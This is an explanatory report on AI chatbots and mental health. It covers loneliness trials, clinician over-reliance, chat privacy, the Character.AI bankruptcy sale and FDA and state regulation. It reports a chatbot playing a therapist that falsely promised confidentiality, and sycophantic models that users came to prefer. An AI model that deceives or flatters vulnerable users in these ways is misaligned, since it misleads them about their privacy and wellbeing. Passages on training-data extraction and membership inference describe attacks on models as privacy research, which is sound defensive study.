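| Pew | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew | US adults under 30 | Emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Pew | US adults | Company | 4% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | Social interactions with LLMs | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
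| Ipsos BVA | Ages 11–25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland | Discussing intimate or personal matters | Nearly 50% |
| Autonomy | UK, ages 18–24 | Any interaction with an AI companion | 80% |

These figures are not comparable, because the surveys asked different people about different things. The period alone can change the result severalfold. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33% had used AI for company or support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Pew and Elon both surveyed Americans in 2026, but "social interactions" is a broader category than "emotional support or advice", and Elon counted only internet users. "Companion" is vaguer still. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening may not think of it as a companion, while another respondent may report having used one after trying a Character.AI persona once out of curiosity.

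Social use of AI appears much less common when researchers count conversations instead of people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 American ChatGPT users. About 80% had used AI for social purposes at some point, but only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

### What randomised trials found

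*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early four-week trial for MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Participants used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

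People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

Two later trials gave some participants another activity instead. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study had 183 participants, and the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with people. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

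UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the other trial, at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, 296 first-year students texted another student they did not know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, although Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not let them do.

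Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer model makes people more attached to it. They found a pattern in the internal numbers of the open model Llama 3.1 that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and talk of its own experiences. Adding this pattern to the model's calculations made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

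In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to four points. Yet people who had the warm versions scored about six points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and inclination to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions did not improve their depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

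The researchers also looked for people who came to like the model less but miss it more, which they treat as an early sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop the pattern. The estimate rises to one in every 11 when warm conversations about emotional topics are compared with cold ones about politics. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and many people who show it may never have a problem. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and by the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of warmth.

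Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that, after three weeks with a sycophantic model, American participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with people. Most participants who could choose between response styles still preferred the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood.

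Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 of these services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

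Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result suggests that AI can replace human contact even when people aren't seeking companionship. Some of those who stopped using AI said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked it. The result calls for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

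These results could be consistent. Using an unfamiliar chatbot for ten minutes a day may displace very little, while an established user who stops has to find other ways to do many things, some of which involve people. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, stopping helped people more if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they spent more time on it each day.

### What happens over a year

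The randomised trials lasted only weeks, and the longer studies are observational. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

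Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they measured all three at the same time, so a person might equally have become unhappy first, then withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot. The links were also weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey.

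Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers say they cannot tell which came first. Together, these studies make it likely that loneliness leads some people to chatbots. The evidence that chatbots then deepen loneliness is weaker, and any average effect appears to be small.

### Using a chatbot in place of care

There is much less evidence on whether chatbots delay or prompt professional help. Surveys that measure only use cannot distinguish people who chat while waiting for therapy from those who chat instead of joining the waiting list. The best evidence that a chatbot can bring people into care is the rise in referrals at English services that introduced Limbic Access. But Limbic Access, unlike ChatGPT, is designed to refer people to a clinic. A ChatGPT user who feels better after a conversation may see less reason to book an appointment.

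To find out whether chatbot use affects when people seek care, researchers could ask people with new symptoms about their chatbot use, then check health records for when they first saw a professional. They could also randomly assign some existing users to a version that regularly encourages them to seek care.

Defenders of chatbots reply that most users are not giving up a therapist. Adequate treatment for depression is rare, and in several trials a chatbot was better than nothing. Suppose 100 depressed people use a chatbot that improves their PHQ-9 scores by two points, but 20 of them skip a treatment that would have improved their scores by five. Those 20 each end up three points worse off than with treatment, a total loss of 60 points, while the other 80 gain a total of 160. On these invented figures, the chatbot would do more harm than good only if over 40% of users gave up treatment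 for it.

However, the average does not show who is worse off. Someone with severe depression or early psychosis has much more to lose from a delay than someone with mild worries, and a small benefit to many other people does not make up for that person's loss. The argument is also weaker for loneliness, where the alternative to a chatbot is often another person rather than a scarce professional, as when students were paired to text each other without therapists.

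A chatbot might be more valuable to people who have nobody to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, gives isolated older adults as an example. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. This is a correlation, and people who already feel worst may be the most likely to seek such support. A trial among isolated adults would be more useful than further trials with students.

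### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians can over-rely on a model too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it enough. In 2021, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested for it in psychiatry by asking 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients in vignettes, with and without recommendations from a machine-learning system. Expert psychopharmacologists had set the correct answers. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. Wrong recommendations that came with a short, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse than when they decided alone.

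That system was not an LLM. In a 2025 trial in general medicine, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. All of them had completed training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

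The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before the change and 22% after. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or in doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

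A similar loss would be harder to detect in psychiatry, which has no simple count of what a clinician should have found. Clinicians are most likely to lose the skills they stop practising. If a scribe writes the description of a patient's mental state, the psychiatrist gets less practice at observing and describing it. The scribe in Gülegen and colleagues' test did worst on that section, so clinicians would be losing the skill they most need to correct its mistakes.

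### Remedies

Expressing uncertainty in a model's answers can make users less likely to believe the wrong ones. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The method works only if these phrases appear mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong, since users would soon ignore a warning on every answer.

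Kirk and colleagues' results favour a less intimate style for limiting emotional dependence. Participants found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and more engaging as the weeks passed. Preventing the model from remembering earlier conversations made little difference to attachment. A company may still hesitate to make its chatbot less warm, because users like warmth at first and can easily switch to a competitor.

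Reminders to take a break and limits on session length are popular proposals, but none of these trials tested them. Zhao and colleagues tested a much stronger measure, two weeks without AI, and found only a small effect on loneliness. Afterwards, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but usage records from some participants showed no significant difference. A daily time limit may also do little to help if the effect depends on which human contacts the chatbot replaces.

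Clinicians can protect their judgement by deciding before they see the model's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this outside medicine in 2021, in an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making people commit to an answer first, or wait for the AI's suggestion, reduced their acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But people liked these designs least, and a busy clinic might switch them off.

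Clinicians can also ask patients about their use of AI, as they would about alcohol or sleep. Specific questions reveal more than asking whether a patient uses a chatbot, because so many people do. A clinician could ask whether the patient has changed a medicine on a chatbot's advice, put off an appointment because of it, or stopped confiding in someone they used to talk to. Nobody has yet shown that these questions improve outcomes, but they take only a minute, and the one about medicines could reveal a dangerous mistake in time to correct it.

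## Privacy of what people disclose

A man who tells his psychiatrist about his heavy drinking can expect it to stay private. If he tells a chatbot, his words go to a company whose obligations depend mostly on its own privacy policy and where he lives.

### What therapists owe their clients

Professional rules, and usually the law, require therapists to keep what clients tell them confidential, with narrow exceptions such as a serious danger to someone or suspected child abuse. In American federal courts, a client can normally also stop a therapist from testifying about their sessions, a privilege the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). American law has no established equivalent for conversations with a chatbot.

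A therapist's duty of confidentiality does not prevent records from being stolen. A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and in 2020 demanded money from patients to keep their records secret. But clients can complain to a licensing body if their therapist reveals a secret, which chatbot users cannot do because chatbots are not licensed.

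Some chatbots promise confidentiality. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". A model playing a therapist generates what a therapist would probably say, but it has no control over what the company does with the chat.

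### From the phone to the company and beyond

A chatbot company normally has to process messages in readable form so that its model can reply. Encryption between the phone and the server keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit, but does not hide it from the company. The table shows what happens to a message sent to a typical general-purpose chatbot.

| Stage | Who may be able to read it | What mainly limits them |
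|---|---|---|
| Phone | Anyone who can open the device or account | Passwords and settings |
| Company servers | Authorised staff, or a hacker | Privacy policy, consumer law, European data protection law |
| Staff review | Employees or contractors who check safety and quality | The same rules, plus their contracts |
| Model training | Staff who prepare the data, and possibly users if the model repeats it | Privacy policy, the user's settings, European data protection law |
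| Outside suppliers | Hosting firms, providers of the underlying model, advertisers | Contracts, consumer law, European data protection law |
| Courts | Judges, lawyers and police with a valid order | Rules on evidence and searches |
| A buyer | The new owner | Sale terms, the old privacy policy, bankruptcy and privacy law |

Staff review of conversations is often a safety measure, as in the Therabot trial and the Ash audit, both with users' consent. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that human reviewers may see a conversation in which a user plans to hurt someone else, and may refer it to the police. Safeguards also create new records, such as the risk scores Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged.

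Users may not know which companies receive what they write. Many apps are built on another company's LLM, and these usually send each message to that company too.

Courts can override a user's wish to delete a chat. In 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. That requirement ended after a few months, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

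### When health privacy law applies

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and companies that handle patients' data on their behalf. Its protection depends on who holds the information, however intimate that information is. HIPAA normally applies to the chats when a clinic hires a company to run a chatbot for its patients, but usually not when someone downloads the same chatbot on their own.

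Patients can disclose information outside HIPAA's protection without noticing. Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, describe an invented patient whose care team recommends a chatbot when he leaves hospital. He tells it things he no longer tells his therapist or family, and this information remains on an outside company's platform under unclear rules. The care team's recommendation alone would not normally bring that company under HIPAA.

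Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead protects personal data whether or not the company holding it provides healthcare. It covers companies based in the European Union and companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. Information about someone's mental health has special protection, and a company may use it only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. Users can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion app that HIPAA would not have covered, €5 million, partly because the developer had no valid legal basis for using people's data.

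### Companies that shared data with advertisers

Where HIPAA does not apply, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In its best-known mental health case, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy service, had promised to keep clients' information private, then gave email addresses and answers from intake questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. An email address on such a list is enough to reveal that its owner has looked for therapy. In 2023, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

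A year later, the FTC acted against Cerebral, which offered online therapy and psychiatric medication. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had sent data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to accept a ban on using health information for most advertising.

Both services employed human clinicians, whose duty of confidentiality did not stop the companies from sharing data. Neither case involved an LLM, but a chatbot company that broke a similar promise could face the same kind of action. Such enforcement comes too late to undo any use advertisers have already made of the data.

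### What users believe

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their chats. One assumed that ChatGPT's terms promised the same confidentiality as the forms she had signed with therapists. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations, and 13 never read privacy policies.

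Most participants saw some danger, and thirteen worried that employers, insurers or others might obtain their chats. Yet some considered emotional disclosures less sensitive than a credit card number, a tendency that Kwesi and colleagues call "intangible vulnerability". If an employer learns of a user's breakdown, the user cannot undo the disclosure the way they could cancel a stolen card.

Ten of the 21 people tried to protect their privacy, mostly by leaving out names and dates. One woman, who was in her late sixties or early seventies, asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book. The other 11 took no precautions because they trusted the company, thought precautions were futile or hoped their data would help others. Several cared more about immediate relief than a distant risk.

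The people interviewed in 2024 were recruited through an online research platform, so the counts don't measure how common these beliefs are in general. The interviews do suggest that a long privacy policy is a poor way to inform someone in distress. Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling users clearly when confidentiality ends, how a company may use their data, where it keeps the data and whether they can delete it. Nine interviewees wanted the chatbot to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and offer privacy options then, but this would require it to classify their mental state.

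### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including "therapists" and "physicians". Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbot led to users' suicides or harmed their mental health. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which means a buyer would generally not inherit its debts or lawsuits.

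If a company's privacy policy prohibits the sale of personal data, American bankruptcy law allows a sale only if it follows the policy, or if the court appoints a privacy ombudsman and considers whether the sale would break other laws. The wording of Character.AI's policy therefore mattered. The policy stated that the company did not sell personal information for money, but it allowed transfers if the company itself was sold.

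The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It asked for an ombudsman, noting that the company had updated the policy in July, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that by the end of November the court had ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

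On 14 November, Character.AI chose a first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company had been set up only the day before and that its backer was secret. The company later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

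The signed contract for Character.AI's $10m sale required a court order that would let chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy, consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 23 November to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and the chats were linked to profiles, IP addresses and any risk scores. Under the proposed terms,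 the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. The attorneys general wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. User data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The company rejected reports that it was selling the data to a data buyer, and said the new owner was committed to its privacy standards. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

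Leaving under-18s' accounts out of the sale answers only part of the objection. The buyer would still get an adult's conversation with a "therapist" about suicidal thoughts. The states had also objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, and someone who wrote them at 16 may now have an adult's account. The exclusion might also miss children who gave a false age. The buyer gets the AI models too, and if the company trained them on minors' chats, leaving out the accounts would not remove what the models had learned.

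There is a reasonable case for moving the data of adults who want to keep using the service, since losing a long chat history could distress them. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in. An opt-in rule would let willing users keep their histories, but the buyer would get less data for its money, and the company's creditors might recover less.

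### Text that a model can reproduce

If a passage in the training data is unusual or appears many times, the model may learn it word for word, and someone who types the beginning may get the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that the open model GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its training data when prompted with the preceding text. Larger models memorised more, and repeated passages were memorised more often. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT, as reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

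An attack on a clinical model was less successful. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretraining on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' names and conditions. Simple methods failed, but the researchers warned that better ones might work. BERT does not write long passages, so whole sentences are harder to extract from it. None of these experiments used therapy conversations, so a therapy chatbot could leak training data at a higher or lower rate.

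A model can also reveal private information about someone without reproducing their text. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tests whether a particular text was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. If the data came only from patients with schizophrenia, a positive result reveals the patient's diagnosis. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) notes that rare examples are especially vulnerable to such attacks, and small mental health datasets contain many of them.

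### Recognising someone without a name

Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a postcode, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. A therapy transcript may contain none of these and still include details that could identify someone, such as being a nurse with twins who moved from Ohio after a fire. LLMs make such clues easier to use. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had GPT-4 guess attributes such as location, age and occupation from people's Reddit posts, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

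A web search may identify someone from details that would not identify them on their own, such as their age and city. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used LLMs with web access to link six of 24 published interviews with scientists to specific papers, and so to their authors, even though Anthropic had removed identifying details from the interviews. Scientists are easier to find than most patients because they publish their work. But patients may describe their lives in far more detail, and a relative or colleague who reads a transcript already knows much about the patient's life.

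American and European law treat such transcripts differently. One way to free a transcript from HIPAA's restrictions is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided the holder does not know that the remaining text could identify the patient. Under the GDPR, a transcript remains personal data as long as someone could reasonably be expected to work out who the speaker is.

### Protections and what they cost

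De-identification software finds names, addresses and dates and replaces them with invented ones. It has to be extremely accurate, because even if it catches each identifier with a probability of 99%, about 40% of transcripts with 50 identifiers will still contain at least one. An LLM can catch subtler clues, but sending transcripts to an outside company exposes them before the identifiers are removed. Rewriting the whole text hides more, though Mandal and colleagues warn that it may also remove phrasing that indicates illness. Recordings are even harder to de-identify, because a patient's voice or face can identify them whatever they say.

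Synthetic data can leak information too. If the model that generates it was trained on data from a small number of real patients, it may reproduce some of that data, and the most unusual patients are at greatest risk. Generating text that differs more from the training data is safer, but the text is blander and less useful.

Developers can also leave the data where it is. In federated learning, each hospital or phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server. Those changes can reveal some of the training data, so Mandal and colleagues suggest adding random noise to them. They cite research in which the noise reduced accuracy most for small datasets, large models and data resembling medical records, conditions common in mental health research.

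Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about any one person. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and every set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D includes one woman's conversations and D′ leaves them out. M is random, so the same data could produce many different models. S might be all the models that complete a particular sentence with her name. Including her conversations can raise the probability of any such result to at most e^ε times what it would be without them, plus a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

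If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a result with a 1% probability without her data has a probability of at most about 1.1% with it. At ε = 8, a value researchers have often used for language models, the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the formula allows that 1% result to become a certainty. Actual leaks may be much rarer than the limit allows, but the guarantee alone provides little assurance of that.

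The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, keeps any single training example from having much influence on the model. It caps how much each example can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the total change before updating the model. But if the developer counts each message as a separate example, someone who wrote 500 messages about the same divorce gets far weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

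The noise and the caps also make models less accurate, particularly on language tasks. Mandal and colleagues add that differential privacy often makes models less fair, because it most suppresses the patterns that few people share. Accuracy could fall most for speakers of languages with little data.

All these methods protect the data used in training, but not the original chats on a company's servers, which staff, courts and a future owner may still be able to read. Running a model on the user's device would avoid that central record, but a phone can run only a fairly small model. A company could also delete chats after a few weeks, but investigators would then have less evidence when a family alleges harm, and researchers would lose the dated conversations they need to find out whether chatbots worsen delusions.

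## Rules for products that offer mental health support

The safety rules for a mental health chatbot depend largely on what its maker says it is for. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention from labels, advertising and other statements. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to a disease, is not a device. The device rules usually don't cover a general-purpose chatbot either, because its developer does not offer it as a treatment, even if thousands of people use it as one.

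### One chatbot, two routes

If a start-up builds a chatbot that leads people through CBT exercises and advertises it as a way to handle everyday stress, the company can release it without a trial or the FDA's permission. Consumer law still forbids deceptive claims.

If the start-up advertises the same software as a treatment for depression, it normally needs FDA authorisation first. It can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the chatbot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, it can apply through the De Novo route, and later products can then use its chatbot as the comparison device. After launch, it must report serious problems and may need approval for major changes. The approval requirement is hard to manage if the chatbot is built on another company's LLM, because that company may change the model without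 the start-up's consent.

Some apps do gain clearance as medical devices. In October 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for adults with schizophrenia (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). It treats negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, alongside ordinary outpatient care. A phase 3 trial supported the application.

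Limbic has used both routes. It offers a public well-being app in North America and, since August 2026, has offered Unpacked as a treatment for depression and anxiety. Patients talk to a voice agent by telephone in 20-minute CBT sessions, and the software uses the same kind of clinical layer around an LLM. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. Clinicians employed by Limbic review the sessions and can take over.

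Companies can also move a product between categories by changing how they describe it. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Earkick, another chatbot company, had changed its product's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The new wording may change the company's legal position, but it does not make the chatbot safer.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025), so the discussion left out the chatbots that most people use.

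FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the panel considered, in which a clinician prescribes an LLM-based therapy device to an adult with major depression who has refused to see a therapist. The FDA asked about the device's benefits and risks, the evidence needed before launch, and monitoring and labelling afterwards. It then varied the case to remove supervision in steps. In the first variation, people with a diagnosis could buy the device without a prescription. In the second, the device diagnosed depression by itself, and in the third, it handled several conditions related to sadness. The FDA also asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger.

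The panel wanted a clinician to check each patient for other causes of the symptoms first, and to agree a plan with the patient in case they got worse. It asked that trials enrol participants who resemble real patients and count missed cases and adverse events, and it doubted that a waitlist was an ideal comparison. It wanted independent investigators to test the unsupervised versions in long, high-quality trials, and thought companies might have to show that the device worked as well as one with human involvement. Members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They wanted large trials in young people, run by specialists, and a device designed for each age group.

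None of the main chatbot trials so far would satisfy all of this. Therabot's developers ran their own trial and compared it with a waitlist, and Limbic Care's trial lasted only six weeks.

The panel wanted companies to keep measuring the same things after launch as in their trials, including symptoms, and to check that the product had not drifted from its intended use. It wanted labels to warn against overuse and explain how the company had tested the product. Several members also wanted the label to name the underlying model. The panel only advises the FDA, which does not have to adopt any of these recommendations.

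### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has started a pilot called TEMPO, in which it agrees not to enforce some of its rules for selected devices. Companies in the pilot can treat patients with their devices before the devices are authorised, but only through ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Under the conditions in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the device must not present a potential for serious risk, and it must accompany treatment supervised by a clinician. The company must collect data on patients' results and is expected to apply for authorisation later. The rules that the FDA may waive include some on informed consent and ethics review.

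The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four medical areas. MedTech Dive reports that by August 2026 the agency had picked four in total, two of them for mental health: Limbic and SonderMind. SonderMind makes an app to accompany therapy or medication.

The FDA pilot that selected Limbic asks for adequate safety data but only a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit. Innolitics is therefore generous in concluding from the selection that the FDA found Limbic's evidence sufficient to put Unpacked on the market. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). The public does not know which of this material persuaded the agency.

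Innolitics also gives test results for the parts of Limbic's layer. The classifier that flags suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 score of 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 31% of the risky messages. The version in Unpacked may be better, and people with known suicidal thoughts cannot join. But some patients hide such thoughts or develop them later, and if the classifier misses their messages, the supervising clinician gets no alert to respond to.

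On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on all kinds of generative AI devices. It suggests rating each device on how independently it acts and on how serious a wrong output would be. The law firm Katten compares the proposed evaluation to a doctor's training. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, possibly with simulated patients, and then have to be shown to work in clinical conditions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as TEMPO does. The advisers, by contrast, wanted strong trials before launch as well.

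FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force and states that it is not draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the consultation would inform future guidance.

As of early December 2026, no mental health chatbot is known to have FDA authorisation. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), confirmed on 20 November that the FDA had authorised none. Two companies advertise a designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation. Unpacked is available to patients only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its usual requirements.

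### What American states require

States have acted faster than the federal government. Legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). The table compares five laws from 2025, as enacted.

| State | Products or people covered | Main requirements | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
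| Utah | Chatbots that people would take for a source of therapy | Disclose that it is AI; do not sell users' messages | May 2025 | Fines up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada | AI providers, clinicians and public schools | Do not claim to provide care, or offer AI programmed to provide it | July 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
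| New York | AI companions | Have a crisis protocol; remind users that it is not human | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Companion chatbots | Have a crisis protocol and publish it; extra protection for minors | January 2026 | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* also limits what therapists may do with AI. They can use it for scheduling and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states", which seems to bar them from using much of the screening software that researchers are developing. The act exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy,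 so a company's description of its product matters here too.

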